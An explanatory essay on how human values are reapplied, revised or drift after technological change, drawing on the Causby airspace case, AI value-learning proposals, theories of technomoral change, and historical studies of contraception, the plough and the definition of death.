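# Applying human values to unforeseen circumstances: how values are reconsidered after technological and social change

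## What does it mean to apply old values to a changed world?

People form their values in one set of circumstances and go on using them in others. A value here means a standard by which a person or a society judges things good or bad, together with the reasons that support the standard. Circumstances usually change slowly, and nobody has to think about how their values apply. But sometimes a new technology, a social upheaval or a discovery produces a situation that the people who held a value never imagined. Someone then has to work out what the value requires there, or whether to keep it at all. Judges, legislators and moral philosophers have long done this. Researchers in artificial intelligence met the same problem when they asked how a machine could learn human values and act on them, and one example they use is an American property dispute of the 1940s.

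### The airspace case

Under the common law, the judge-made law that the United States inherited from England, a landowner also owned the space above the land, with no upper limit. Lawyers cited the Latin maxim *cujus est solum, ejus est usque ad coelum*, meaning that the owner of the soil owns up to the sky. After the aeroplane was invented, a literal reading of this rule made every flight a trespass on every property along its route. Congress partly resolved the problem with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which, as amended in 1938, gave citizens a public right to fly through "navigable air space", the space above the minimum safe altitudes that the aviation authority prescribed. The law below those altitudes stayed uncertain until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Causby* in 1946.

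Thomas Lee and Tinie Causby raised chickens on 2.8 acres outside Greensboro, North Carolina, and their barn stood 2,220 feet from the end of an airport runway. In 1942 the federal government began flying military aircraft, including four-engined bombers, from the airport. The approved glide path crossed the farm at 83 feet, which was 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the highest tree. Pilots used this runway only about 4 percent of the time for takeoffs and 7 percent for landings, but when they did, many planes came close together. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as ten in one day and about 150 in all. The Causbys slept badly and gave up the chicken business.

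They sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, found that the government had taken an easement (a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose) and put the loss at $2,000. The government appealed, arguing that the flights were authorised, that no plane had physically invaded the property, and that in any case a landowner does not own air he has never built in.

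Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the majority, said the old maxim "has no place in the modern world". If it did, he reasoned, every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits, and private owners would hold airspace that properly belongs to the public. So flying high over someone's land is not trespass, and the landowner can neither forbid it nor charge for it.

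Douglas then said that this principle did not decide the Causbys' case. An owner who cannot keep others out of the air just above the ground cannot put up a building, plant a tree or run a fence. Owning land therefore has to include as much of the space above it as the owner can occupy or use along with the land, even if he has built nothing there. Douglas compared the bombers to an elevated railway crossing the farm at the same height, which everyone would recognise as a partial taking even if none of its supports stood on the land. The approved glide path did not help the government, because the minimum safe altitudes ran from 300 to 1,000 feet, depending on the aircraft, the terrain and the time of day. A plane at 83 feet was therefore below the airspace that Congress had opened to the public. Flights "so low and so frequent" that they directly interfere with the use of the land are a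 taking, for which the government has to pay.

The farmers won, but the Supreme Court did not settle their $2,000 award. It sent the case back because the lower court had not said whether the easement was permanent or temporary.

Much of the later literature leaves out the second half of this ruling, in which the Causbys won. In *Free Culture* (2004), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described centuries of property law vanishing in a paragraph and the farmers' private interest giving way to an obvious public gain. He conceded in an endnote that the Court had found there "could be" a taking, but a reader of the main text would suppose that the Causbys lost. The Technology Liberation Front blog post *Lessig and Causby* (2007) criticized one of his talks for the same omission. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala took the example from Lessig in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) and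 also left out the farmers' victory.

The omission changes the lesson. In the short version, an old entitlement gives way when it obstructs a useful technology, and anyone who had learned only that would have expected the government to win. In the full version, what an owner needs to use his land largely explains both why high flights are free and why low ones cost money. Even so, the half Sotala left out is fairly good evidence for his guess that lawmakers felt able to limit ownership because the limit "did not substantially weaken the position of landowners".

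### What Sotala asked of a model of values

Sotala set out criteria that a model of human values must meet before an AI system could sensibly rely on it. One was that the model should handle cases where "our understanding of the world, or the world itself, changes dramatically" and people have to reconsider how their existing values apply.

The aeroplane is a change in the world itself. The Wright brothers first flew a powered machine heavier than air in 1903, and within four decades bombers were crossing a chicken farm at 83 feet. The maxim that a landowner's rights run up to the heavens can also illustrate a change in understanding. According to Lessig, scholars had long puzzled over whether it made the landowner the owner of the stars. If the sky is a fixed vault over a motionless earth, the column above a field at least ends in a particular place. On a rotating planet, the column sweeps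 past different stars from one hour to the next, so "up to the heavens" doesn't describe anything a person could own. This is only an illustration, since no lawsuit depended on it, but it shows how a rule can stop making sense without any new machine or behaviour.

Sotala complained that the standard formal tools cannot handle either kind of change. In economics and decision theory, a preference is just a disposition to choose one option over others, given the state of the agent and the state of the world. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as though it were maximising the average of such numbers. Human choices often fail those conditions, but Sotala thought the most serious problem was that preferences and utility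 functions leave out the reasons why an agent prefers one option to another.

*How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019), an article for the Future of Life Institute, gives an example from an interview with Sotala. A driver will take a toll road that saves five minutes if the toll is five dollars, but not if it is ten. A utility function that awards 7 points for the five minutes and deducts 1 point per dollar reproduces both choices, scoring the five-dollar toll at plus 2 and the ten-dollar toll at minus 3. If the driver is having a heart attack and heading to an emergency room, the function still scores the ten-dollar toll at minus 3. As Sotala put it, "Utility functions describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior", so a system that has only the function cannot detect when something else should override the wish to save money.

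A defender of utility functions can reply that such a function could cover medical emergencies and give them enormous weight. That is true, so Sotala's objection is best read as one about learning. The driver's ordinary commutes don't show how much weight an emergency should get. To work that out, we have to know why the driver cared about money and minutes in the first place. Similarly, a record that people favoured unlimited ownership of the space above their land doesn't help settle whether aircraft may fly over it unless we also know what the ownership was for.

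A value learner is an AI system that infers human values from evidence and acts on what it infers. Sotala's *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015) starts from an early formal version by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's learner keeps a pool of candidate utility functions, each with a probability. It scores every available action under each candidate, weights the scores by the candidates' probabilities, and takes the action *a* with the highest total, Σᵢ P(Uᵢ) × E[Uᵢ | *a*]. Sotala called this a reasonable but very general starting point, since it includes no criterion for judging whether a candidate function is correct. That problem remains even if one rejects his own proposal, which ties values to emotion and learned reward.

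### Reapplication, revision and drift

Reapplying a value means working out what it requires in a situation it was not formed for, without changing the value itself. Revising a value means making a lasting change to it that carries over to other situations. Suppose the people of a town have always thought it wrong to read a neighbour's letters. If e-mail arrives and they conclude that reading a neighbour's e-mail is also wrong, they have reapplied the value. If they instead argue the matter through, decide that privacy matters less than they had thought, and stop minding about paper letters as well, they have revised it. If their attitudes change in the same way over twenty years without anybody having considered or endorsed the change, this is called value drift.

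In the letters example the cases come apart easily because the example was built that way. The airspace case is harder.

There is a good argument that the Court only reapplied an old value. In *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine*, Claeys attacks what he calls the "ad coelum fable", in which judges had to throw out a rigid old rule when aircraft came, and he names Lessig among those who tell it. He argues that at least some jurists had always treated the maxim as a means of letting people make beneficial use of land. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist often quoted for the maxim, also listed air among the things that remain in common and that a person holds only while using them. In *Galbraith v. Oliver*, an 1867 suit by residents against a coal-burning flour mill, the judge recited the maxim as theory but said that in practice an owner can claim only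 as much of the surrounding air as he needs to stay healthy and comfortable and to keep his property safe. That ruling came 36 years before the first aeroplane, and it is close to what Douglas wrote about the Causbys' farm.

Claeys has a stake in this, since he is developing a theory of property based on productive labour and thinks the overflight cases support it. He acknowledges that Douglas's opinion in *Causby* is awkward for his theory, and rests his argument on other overflight decisions. The first half of the opinion is mostly about the public interest in open airways, which looks like a new consideration that outweighs an old right. The second half, which discusses fences and trees, reads much more like the judge's opinion in *Galbraith*.

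Lessig's account supports revision, because ideas "as solid as rock in one age crumble in another". Justice Hugo Black's dissent in *Causby* offers another argument for revision, though he opposed the ruling for the farmers. He thought the majority had stretched the idea of a taking further than anyone had before. He argued that noise and glare were at best grounds for an ordinary damages claim, and that nobody would seriously say that loud cars on a highway take possession of the houses beside it. He wanted to leave the adjustment to Congress. Black therefore saw the ruling for the farmers as the new step, although it can look like the conservative half of the decision.

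Whether the Court changed the old value or kept it depends a good deal on how the value is stated. The Court changed it if the value was "an owner controls everything above his land", but if it was "an owner should be able to use and enjoy his land", the Court kept it and worked out what it meant under a flight path. Both statements appear in the old sources, and the facts of the case do not show which one is correct.

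The definition of revision suggests a partial check. A revised value carries over to other situations, so one can look at whether people now judge familiar cases differently. In *Causby* they mostly did not. Douglas cited with approval the old remedy against a neighbour's overhanging structure, which supports reapplication in the case of ownership. For the idea of a taking, the relevant case is Black's highway example. If courts had later relied on *Causby* to compensate householders for ordinary traffic noise, his charge would look much stronger. But whoever has to decide the first case can't use this check, because it requires time and further cases.

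A court can reason carefully from a premise that nobody ever examined. Congress legislated, lawyers argued and a dissenter objected in print, so "drift" seems a poor word for what happened. But Douglas's stated reason for dropping the maxim was that "common sense revolts" at it, and common sense had itself changed since the Wright brothers. Lessig describes farmers surrounded by a new view of what was reasonable, which the technology had brought with it and which they were in no position to resist.

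### Cases that no past judgement covers

In the 2019 interview, Sotala said that AI systems still did work simple enough for researchers to enter the relevant values by hand. He did not expect this to last. More capable systems would need models that let them "roughly figure out our evaluations in totally novel situations", including kinds of situation that people had not anticipated and so could not have included in the training data.

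Land law illustrates the problem such a system would face. According to a 1930 federal decision that Claeys cites, the maxim had come up before aircraft in trespass suits over nesting birds, overhanging branches and structures, telephone wires, ammunition shot over and into a property, and a horse that kicked the plaintiff through a fence. A learner of Dewey's kind could train on these disputes with two candidates in its pool: one on which owners control the whole column of air, and one on which they control as much of it as they can use. All the disputes took place near the ground, where the two candidates give much the same answers, so the learner would finish training with about the probabilities it started with. It could still decide the case of a bomber at 83 feet, because both candidates favour the farmer. But an airliner at 10,000 feet trespasses under the first candidate and not under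 the second, so the learner's verdict would depend on its starting probabilities, however many more suits about branches and telephone wires it trained on.

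## In what ways does new technology unsettle values?

When aircraft first let people fly over other people's land, judges had to decide how high a landowner's rights reached. Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for changes in moral beliefs or practices that technology helps bring about. Much of their work examines single cases, but later writers also draw on two general accounts. One lists the ways a technology can affect morality, and the other describes what people do when they can't tell from their existing values how to judge a new situation.

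### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, distinguish six mechanisms through which technology changes morality, in three domains: how people make decisions, how they relate to others, and how they perceive the world. They define moral change as a change in what people believe to be good or right, and in how they act on those beliefs. They leave open whether moral truth ever changes.

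Technology most obviously unsettles values by adding options. People with only a wired telephone were out of reach once they left the house, and nobody could blame them. A mobile phone lets them answer from almost anywhere, so not answering becomes a choice they may have to defend. Technology can also remove options, as when an alcohol interlock stops a drunk driver from starting a car. But someone, perhaps a court, first gained the option of installing the interlock, and Danaher and Sætra think the number of options usually grows across society.

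Technology also changes the risks of a decision. Most people hesitate to insult someone face to face, partly because the other person may retaliate. An anonymous commenter on YouTube runs much less risk. Technology can also increase the risk. A girl in a conservative religious community could once break its rules in private among friends, but now any of them may be carrying a camera.

Technology can create new relationships, including relationships with machines. Danaher and Sætra have disagreed about these in their other work. Danaher is among the optimists who think a relationship with a robot can be valuable, while Sætra has called love for a robot "deficient" because it rests on power, convenience and control instead of mutuality and respect.

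Existing relationships change when technology alters what people expect of each other. Laundry once took up a lot of women's time. According to research by Greenwood, washing machines and other appliances let women consider careers outside the home, and people then came to expect women to have them. Shehan and Moras argue that people instead came to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing and stayed at home. In both accounts the washing machine changed the burdens within the household, so Danaher and Sætra don't choose between them.

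Technology can also shift power within a relationship. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers. Until about 2000, their customers usually knew little about prices and found it hard to leave a negotiation once they were in the showroom, and salespeople frequently lied to them. Customers who bought by phone or online could compare dealers and hang up, and Barley found that salespeople became more honest in response.

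Finally, new technology can change how people perceive things. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound changed how expectant parents see a foetus. A scan presents it as a separate being and measures signs of its health, so the parents begin to see it as a possible patient, and the pregnancy becomes something they choose to continue. The effect depends on what they already believed. Someone who thought that a foetus deserves protection will probably think so more firmly after seeing the scan.

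One technology can work through several of these mechanisms at once. A moral change in one area can also produce another elsewhere, which Danaher and Sætra call a second-order effect, and people can accept the first change without deciding on the second. They cite Adshade's argument that contraception weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage. On Adshade's account, this led to more births outside marriage, because some couples used no contraception or it failed, and those births then lost much of their stigma.

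The list shows where a technology puts pressure on morality, but not whether a value has changed. Someone who resents an unanswered call may always have thought that friends should be reachable when they can be, in which case the mobile phone only removed the excuse of being unreachable. The car salesmen's view of lying may not have changed either. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, gives a stronger reason not to infer values from behaviour. In Sudan, Burkina Faso and several other countries, surveys found that female genital cutting was more widespread than support for it. People can follow a rule that most of them privately reject if each believes that the others approve of it and would punish anyone who broke it. A technology that let them learn each other's opinions could end such a practice without changing what anyone personally thought good.

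*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts such as "reproductive autonomy" channel the effects of all three domains. Löhr (2026), in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, similarly describes technologies that create situations existing concepts cannot fully explain. Gene editing, for instance, strains the concept of health, and autonomous weapons strain the concept of responsibility. In such cases, people have to do more than apply their existing values.

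### Values as hypotheses

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) examines how new technology unsettles values. It builds on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey, a leading pragmatist. Pragmatists treat ideas as tools and judge them largely by how well they work in practice.

Dewey divided valuation into two stages. People first react to a situation, almost by instinct, with liking or unease. They may then ask whether they ought to value what they first valued. As he put it, "The fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability". He used the word "value" for the immediate reaction, for the good that people bring about by judging and acting, and for the general notion, such as justice, that they carry from one situation to the next. Van de Poel and Kudina use the word only for general notions, which they describe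 as tools for evaluation that carry over from earlier experience and that a society shares to some extent.

Dewey called working out what to do "inquiry". It starts from an *indeterminate situation*, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet name the problem. They first have to define the problem, and their existing values help them see what is morally at stake. They then look for a solution among rules that worked in similar situations. These rules are hypotheses, and people have to reinterpret them for each new case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, privacy was a reason for contact-tracing apps to store information on each user's phone rather than in a central database.

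Dewey thought that inquiry continues after people propose a solution. They have to carry it out and see whether it settles the situation, and if it doesn't, they try another. They may also find that a value they started with was unhelpful, or that they now understand it differently.

Van de Poel and Kudina claim that technology creates new indeterminate situations, often without anyone intending or foreseeing them. People's immediate reactions to such a situation conflict with the general values they bring to it, and this conflict prompts an inquiry. Technology therefore changes values indirectly, through this inquiry. The process can repeat, because a device or rule that people adopt as a solution may create a new problem.

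### Three outcomes

Van de Poel and Kudina use an imagined lunch to illustrate the possible outcomes of an inquiry. Jane is very hungry, and she and her brother Bob have only four slices of bread. She wants them all, but she also believes in sharing. After some thought she concludes that she may take three, because she is hungrier than Bob and would be satisfied with one slice in his place, though they admit that she ought to consult him. If she has reinterpreted justice for this lunch only, they call it *value dynamism*. If she and many other people reach similar conclusions about other goods, and the shared idea of justice moves from equal shares to shares according to need, they call it *value adaptation*. In *value emergence*, inquiry produces a new value rather than adapting an older one. For example, a society with no notion of sharing might develop one after many quarrels over food,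 as people who are sometimes lucky and sometimes not discover that sharing works better than hoarding.

Van de Poel and Kudina's example of dynamism is Google Glass, a headset with a camera and an internet connection that Google introduced in 2013. Google considered its users' privacy, which it understood as control over one's own information. This did little to protect the people around those users, who could not see whether a wearer was filming and became suspicious of the device on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms. Some called it "the end of privacy as we know it". According to earlier studies by Kudina and other colleagues, people responded by developing new understandings of privacy, including one about civil inattention, the courtesy by which strangers in public avoid watching each other closely. Van de Poel and Kudina classify the case as dynamism in so far as these understandings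 stayed specific to Glass, and as adaptation if they spread to the wider debate about digital technology.

Van de Poel and Kudina use the right to be forgotten as an example of adaptation. Early internet users valued being able to store and retrieve everything. Later, a teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photograph showing alcohol bottles, and someone who had long since served a sentence could not find work because the conviction was the first search result for their name. People began asking companies to remove such material, and in 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a right to demand removal in the *Google Spain* case. Van de Poel and Kudina interpret this change as the result of many separate inquiries that together brought out a neglected value and gave it a new meaning.

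Sustainability took much longer. Plato already worried about the damage that farming and mining could do, and the term dates from 1713, when it referred to the replenishment of German forests. Van de Poel and Kudina call sustainability at this stage a "proto-value", which people used to deal with local problems but had not yet generalized. Until the 1960s most people judged technology by progress, efficiency and prosperity. The atomic bombings, the harm that pesticides did to wildlife and later the Chernobyl accident made it harder to judge technology that way, and television spread the pictures. In 1987 a United Nations commission published the Brundtland report on development and the environment, after which sustainability became a standard by which people around the world judge new projects.

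Dynamism corresponds roughly to reapplication, and adaptation to revision. Emergence is neither, since there is no earlier value to reapply or revise.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Van de Poel and Kudina do not claim that their cases fit the three types exactly. After a reviewer's objection, they conceded that the right to be forgotten might illustrate any of them. Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act of 1974 already let people leave some convictions behind after a period, so the internet may only have required a new balance between old values. But the wish to have information forgotten looks like the opposite of the wish to store it all, which suggests that something new emerged. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) cites their paper for this example and describes the right as an emergent value.

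Part of the trouble is the test for telling dynamism from adaptation, which is whether the new interpretation carries over to other situations. A value that people apply consistently will carry over to similar situations even if it never changes. Suppose Jane always believed that everyone's hunger counts equally. She will give more bread to whoever is hungrier at every meal, and her friends may come to do the same with other goods, but her value hasn't changed. She has revised it only if she used to think that equal shares were fair even when one person was much hungrier.

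As with *Causby*, how people judge the old cases is more informative. Suppose someone wants a search engine to stop showing an old conviction but is content for the newspaper report to stay in a library archive. This person has probably kept the old attitude to public records, which were open to anyone but took effort to find, and has worked out what it requires now that a search takes seconds. If the same person now wants the library to destroy its copy as well, that looks like a revision of the old attitude.

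The emergence of a new value is the hardest outcome to establish. Van de Poel and Kudina argue that no existing value could "singlehandedly" deal with the global scope of sustainability, but several old values together might have. People have long thought it wrong to ruin what their children will inherit, and that belief, combined with the discovery that industry can damage the whole planet, accounts for much of sustainability. In favour of emergence, Hopster (2022) points out in *Future value change* that sustainability does not seem to reduce to any item on the usual philosophical lists of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health.

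Some changes fit none of the three types. Values can lose their force. Hopster notes that English society once treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter and now hardly treats it as a moral matter at all. Values can also change in weight while keeping their meaning. Van de Poel and Kudina mention research suggesting that health and safety gained importance relative to privacy and democracy early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that this shift partly reversed later. The part that reversed does not count as a revision, because a revision has to last.

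### Change without unease

An inquiry in Dewey's sense begins when someone feels that something is wrong, but Nickel describes changes that begin without that feeling. He rejects what he calls the Simple Change Model, in which a technology leads nearly everyone in a society to replace one set of values with another, and adds two further patterns.

In emergent change, a group acquires values for an activity that is new to them, without replacing earlier ones. Nickel imagines Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s, who discovers the early internet and learns to prize open access and playful anonymity there. Jones feels no conflict, though conflict may arise later if people with other values arrive online or the online values spread elsewhere. In differential change, a technology changes the values of different groups in different directions. Nickel's example is polarisation on social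 media, where people who began with moderately different values drift further apart and don't seem to notice at first that their own values have changed.

Polarisation of this kind is value drift, since nobody considered or endorsed the change, and van de Poel and Kudina's account explains it poorly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing crises, also lists settling into new routines without much public debate as one form of value change. Nickel admits that nobody has yet validated his categories empirically, and scholars still dispute how online polarisation works.

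The philosopher Nigel Pleasants grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes, and cannot remember any moment when he gave them up. He therefore looks mainly to social structure to explain how such attitudes change. Nickel replies that small, ordinary adjustments in individuals may matter even if people don't remember them, and that people's perplexity helps explain why some societies reach a stalemate. Nickel's model leaves open whether values belong to people or to people in particular contexts. For example, many employees accept monitoring at the office that they would reject at home, and the two attitudes conflict only when they start working from home.

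### When the new technology is AI

Recent work on AI is mostly about expected changes. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, consider networks of AI agents that could order tests or adjust medication with little human involvement. They distinguish *morally relevant consequences*, such as biased or mistaken diagnoses, which people can judge by existing standards, from *moral consequences*, which change those standards. For instance, if software outperforms doctors at some diagnoses, patients may stop trusting the doctor's authority as an expert. The preprint applies Danaher and Sætra's three domains to such possibilities, but hospitals have tested few of these networks, so the changes it describes are reasoned expectations that have not yet been observed.

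There is more direct evidence for another route, in which the technology is used to persuade people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed moral vignettes with a persuasive chatbot. One condition aimed to make their judgements stricter, another aimed to make them more lenient, and a third served as a control. Participants changed their ratings of how immoral the acts were, and the changes lasted at least two weeks, which is too long to be explained by a passing mood. But a rating of a particular act is narrower than a value, and the effects on how much punishment people favoured were less consistent, which is a reason to doubt that their whole outlook had changed.

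Some people's views of AI may be hard to change. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) summarizes a survey of Americans in which most opponents of AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. If so, they are not treating their values as hypotheses that evidence of safety and benefit could count against. Some may object to AI on other grounds, and people are not always good at predicting what would persuade them.

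### Can a change of values be a mistake?

Dewey's account leaves some room for mistakes, because an inquiry can fail. Van de Poel and Kudina stress that whether a solution works depends largely on the external world, not on what people believe. If a gym adopts a rule about Glass and wearers keep filming in the locker room, the rule has failed even if members are proud of it.

But unease can also end because people get used to something. Suppose nobody restricts Glass, and after ten years people no longer mind being filmed. People judge whether an inquiry has succeeded partly by their values, but van de Poel and Kudina allow those values to change during the inquiry, so they would judge the matter settled. A pragmatist can answer that the filming still has consequences, such as lost jobs, which will cause new unease. This answer works if the harm eventually makes someone unhappy, but it is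 much less convincing if people adjust to the harm completely.

In his separate paper, van de Poel deals with this by distinguishing between explaining a value change and judging it. One can accept a full explanation of why people changed their minds and still call the result progress, regress, morally neutral or too uncertain to judge. It is hard to find a standard for that judgement. Realists hold that values exist independently of what anyone thinks, which makes mistakes easy to define, but they have trouble explaining how people find out what the values are. If values are desires instead, people can easily know them, but then a change in desire seems to change what is valuable, leaving nothing for people to be mistaken about.

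More refined theories use the desires that people would have on reflection. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want not to want it. The philosopher Graham Oddie examined a version in which people who care about each other adjust their desires to account for everyone else's. Under fairly weak conditions, the group ends up wanting the same things. But if one member cares only about himself, the others may come to want exactly what he wants, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

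Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. A change in values is justified if new information or experience justifies the new belief, and a change without such support can be a mistake even when nobody knows the final moral truth. This fits technology because people often learn what a device does to their lives only after using it. It doesn't fully solve the Glass problem, though. Ten years of being filmed is also experience, and someone still has to decide whether the resulting indifference is evidence that filming is harmless or merely an effect of habit.

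The proposal gives a way to assess the chatbot experiment. If a participant became stricter after hearing about a harm they had overlooked, the change may have been justified. But because participants' judgements moved in whichever direction the researchers had chosen for each condition, the shifts are weak evidence that participants learned anything about right and wrong.

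## What does history show about values after technological change?

Van de Poel and Kudina used Google Glass and similar cases to illustrate kinds of value change, without trying to measure how much of the change the technology caused. Economists have tried to measure this for contraception and the plough. Nobody has done so for the definition of death or in vitro fertilisation (IVF), but in those cases it is easier to see who had to make a decision and what they decided.

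### Contraception and premarital sex

In 1900, about 6 percent of American women had had premarital sex by age 19. A century later, about 75 percent had. Approval came more slowly. In 1968, about 40 percent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15 percent of women told pollsters that it was not wrong or was wrong only sometimes. By 1983, 73 percent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, and 45 percent of women held that view.

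Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, built a mathematical model to see whether better contraception could account for the change. They estimated the risk of pregnancy from the methods young women used, if any, and how well each one worked. For a sexually active young woman, the risk of becoming pregnant within a year fell from 72 percent in 1900 to 28 percent in 2002. The pill contributed little among teenagers, because few of them took it. The share of teenagers who used any method doubled from 40 to 80 percent, and the methods improved. So the "technology" in this study includes the spread of knowledge by doctors, schools and birth control clinics.

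A girl in the model weighs her enjoyment of sex against the expected cost of a pregnancy. She has sex if her enjoyment exceeds a threshold:

l* = (1 − π) × [S − P + (A₀ − A₁)]

Here π is the chance of avoiding pregnancy throughout the teenage years, S is the shame she would feel at a birth outside marriage, and P is the relief from shame when many of her peers are also having sex. A₀ − A₁ is what she would later lose in work and marriage because of such a birth. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimated that the risk of pregnancy over the teenage years, 1 − π, fell from 45 to 20 percent. If nothing in the brackets changed, the threshold would fall by more than half, and many more girls would be above it.

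Parents put effort into teaching this shame because they care about their daughter's prospects. Their incentive depends on the square of the risk of pregnancy, which fell from about 0.20 to 0.04. The risk is squared because shame deters a girl only in so far as she may become pregnant, and the parents suffer a loss only if she does. For most of the century, another effect in the model offset this decline. As sex became safer, more girls came close to the point where a little extra shame could change their decision. Parents in the model therefore keep up their teaching until the 1980s and then cut it sharply, which looks like a sudden revolution in attitudes although contraception had been improving fairly steadily.

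In the simulation, the share of girls having premarital sex rises from 26 to 64 percent. This 38-point increase is roughly 55 percent of the 69-point increase in the historical data. In an extended version, churches and the state also stigmatise births outside marriage, partly to save on charity. The starting share then drops to 17 percent, and the simulated rise is about 68 percent of the historical one. These ratios are not clean estimates of contraception's effect. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit the United States around 2000, so the test is how well it reproduces 1900, and both versions start with far too much premarital sex. They also built the model so that rising incomes could not affect sexual behaviour, arguing that incomes had risen considerably between 1600 and 1900 without such an effect. That may be right, but the model therefore can't test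 income as a rival explanation.

One of their experiments kept parental teaching at its 1900 level while contraception improved, which helps separate changed behaviour from changed values. By the end, 53 percent of girls had premarital sex, compared with 64 percent when parents adjusted their teaching. So about 27 points of the 38-point rise came from girls responding to a lower risk, even though parents taught the old morality as hard as ever. Inferring the change in values from the change in behaviour would therefore greatly overestimate it.

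Shame seems to matter outside the model too. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used data from interviews with American teenagers in 1994 and 1996 to study girls who had not had sex by the first interview. Girls whose sense of shame was weaker by one standard deviation (a typical difference between girls) were about 5 percentage points more likely to have had sex by the second interview. This is a correlation, and the measure of shame also included religiosity.

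Churches and courts had enforced the old norm against premarital sex for centuries. Prosecutions for it, including those of married couples whose child was conceived before the wedding, made up 53 percent of criminal cases in Essex County, Massachusetts, between 1700 and 1785. Under English common law an illegitimate child was *filius nullius*, nobody's child, with no right to inherit from either parent. The U.S. Supreme Court began to strike down such rules in 1968, and France removed the concept of illegitimacy from its civil code in 2005. Some Protestant churches relaxed their teaching in the 1970s and 1980s, while the Catholic Church still opposes nearly all contraception.

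### The plough and women's work

In surveys taken around 2000, the share of people who agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce ranged from 3.6 percent in Iceland to 99.6 percent in Egypt. The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that such differences go back to farming tools. A heavy plough takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with minding children, especially when animals pull it, whereas a hoe is easier for women to use and to put down. Where people ploughed, men therefore worked the fields and women worked at home, and people came to see this as natural.

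Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether ancestral plough use is linked to gender roles today. They used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialisation, and first checked that women in plough societies did less of the farming. On a scale from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women do), plough use was associated with a score 0.88 lower, a large difference given a standard deviation of 1.0. They then matched the groups to 7,612 present-day languages and a world population map to estimate how many people in each country or district had ancestors who ploughed. Where more people had such ancestors, women were less likely to have paid work, own firms or hold political office, and attitudes to women's employment were less equal. The pattern also appeared among people in the same country and in the same district.

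Societies that already wanted women at home may have been more willing to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used the suitability of land for different cereals, which affected plough adoption but, they argued, had no other connection with views about women. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers have to prepare a lot of ground quickly. Both sets of crops are ancient, give similar yields and are made into flour, porridge or beer. Groups did not choose their soil and climate, so if those on wheat land have less equal norms today, the plough is a plausible reason. The results agreed with the simpler comparisons, even after accounting for temperature, rainfall, soil depth and slope. The argument still assumes that wheat land did not shape gender roles in some other way, such as through the kind of state that grew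 up there. Plough societies did tend to have more complex political systems, and although Alesina and colleagues controlled for this, nobody can rule out every such route.

They also tested whether the effect persists in people's beliefs or only in laws and labour markets. Children of immigrants in the United States and Europe grow up under the same institutions as their neighbours, but their parents bring different traditions. Those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal views about gender roles, and the women among them were less likely to work. Immigrant families also differ in ways that surveys miss, but it is hard to see how the labour market of a country their parents had left could explain this result by itself.

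The effect has therefore outlasted the work that caused it. Alesina and colleagues found it in industrial countries and in people who may never have seen a plough. They could not say how long it takes to fade, because they did not know when most groups first adopted the plough. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), a comparative study by philosophers of technology, describes the effect as highly robust but relatively small, as one would expect when so much else influences gender roles.

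Alesina and colleagues explain the persistence partly by treating cultural beliefs as rules of thumb. Working out the best thing to do in every situation is hard, so people follow a general rule about what is right. The rule is useful because they don't have to reconsider it each time, but this is also why they may keep following it after their circumstances change. Laws can also entrench a rule. For example, a society that expects women to stay at home may give them weaker property rights, which makes it harder for them to leave.

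### The ventilator and the definition of death

Doctors used to pronounce a patient dead when the heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. The brain stopped working within minutes of the heart, so nobody needed to say which one determined death. Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals in the 1950s, could keep air moving and the heart beating in a patient whose brain had been destroyed. In December 1967, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, which made it urgent to know whether such a patient was alive.

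In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed treating a permanently non-functioning brain as death. The bedside signs were no response to any stimulus, no movement or breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the diagnosis, and doctors were to repeat the tests a day later. The committee gave two practical reasons for its proposal: such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and outdated criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation.

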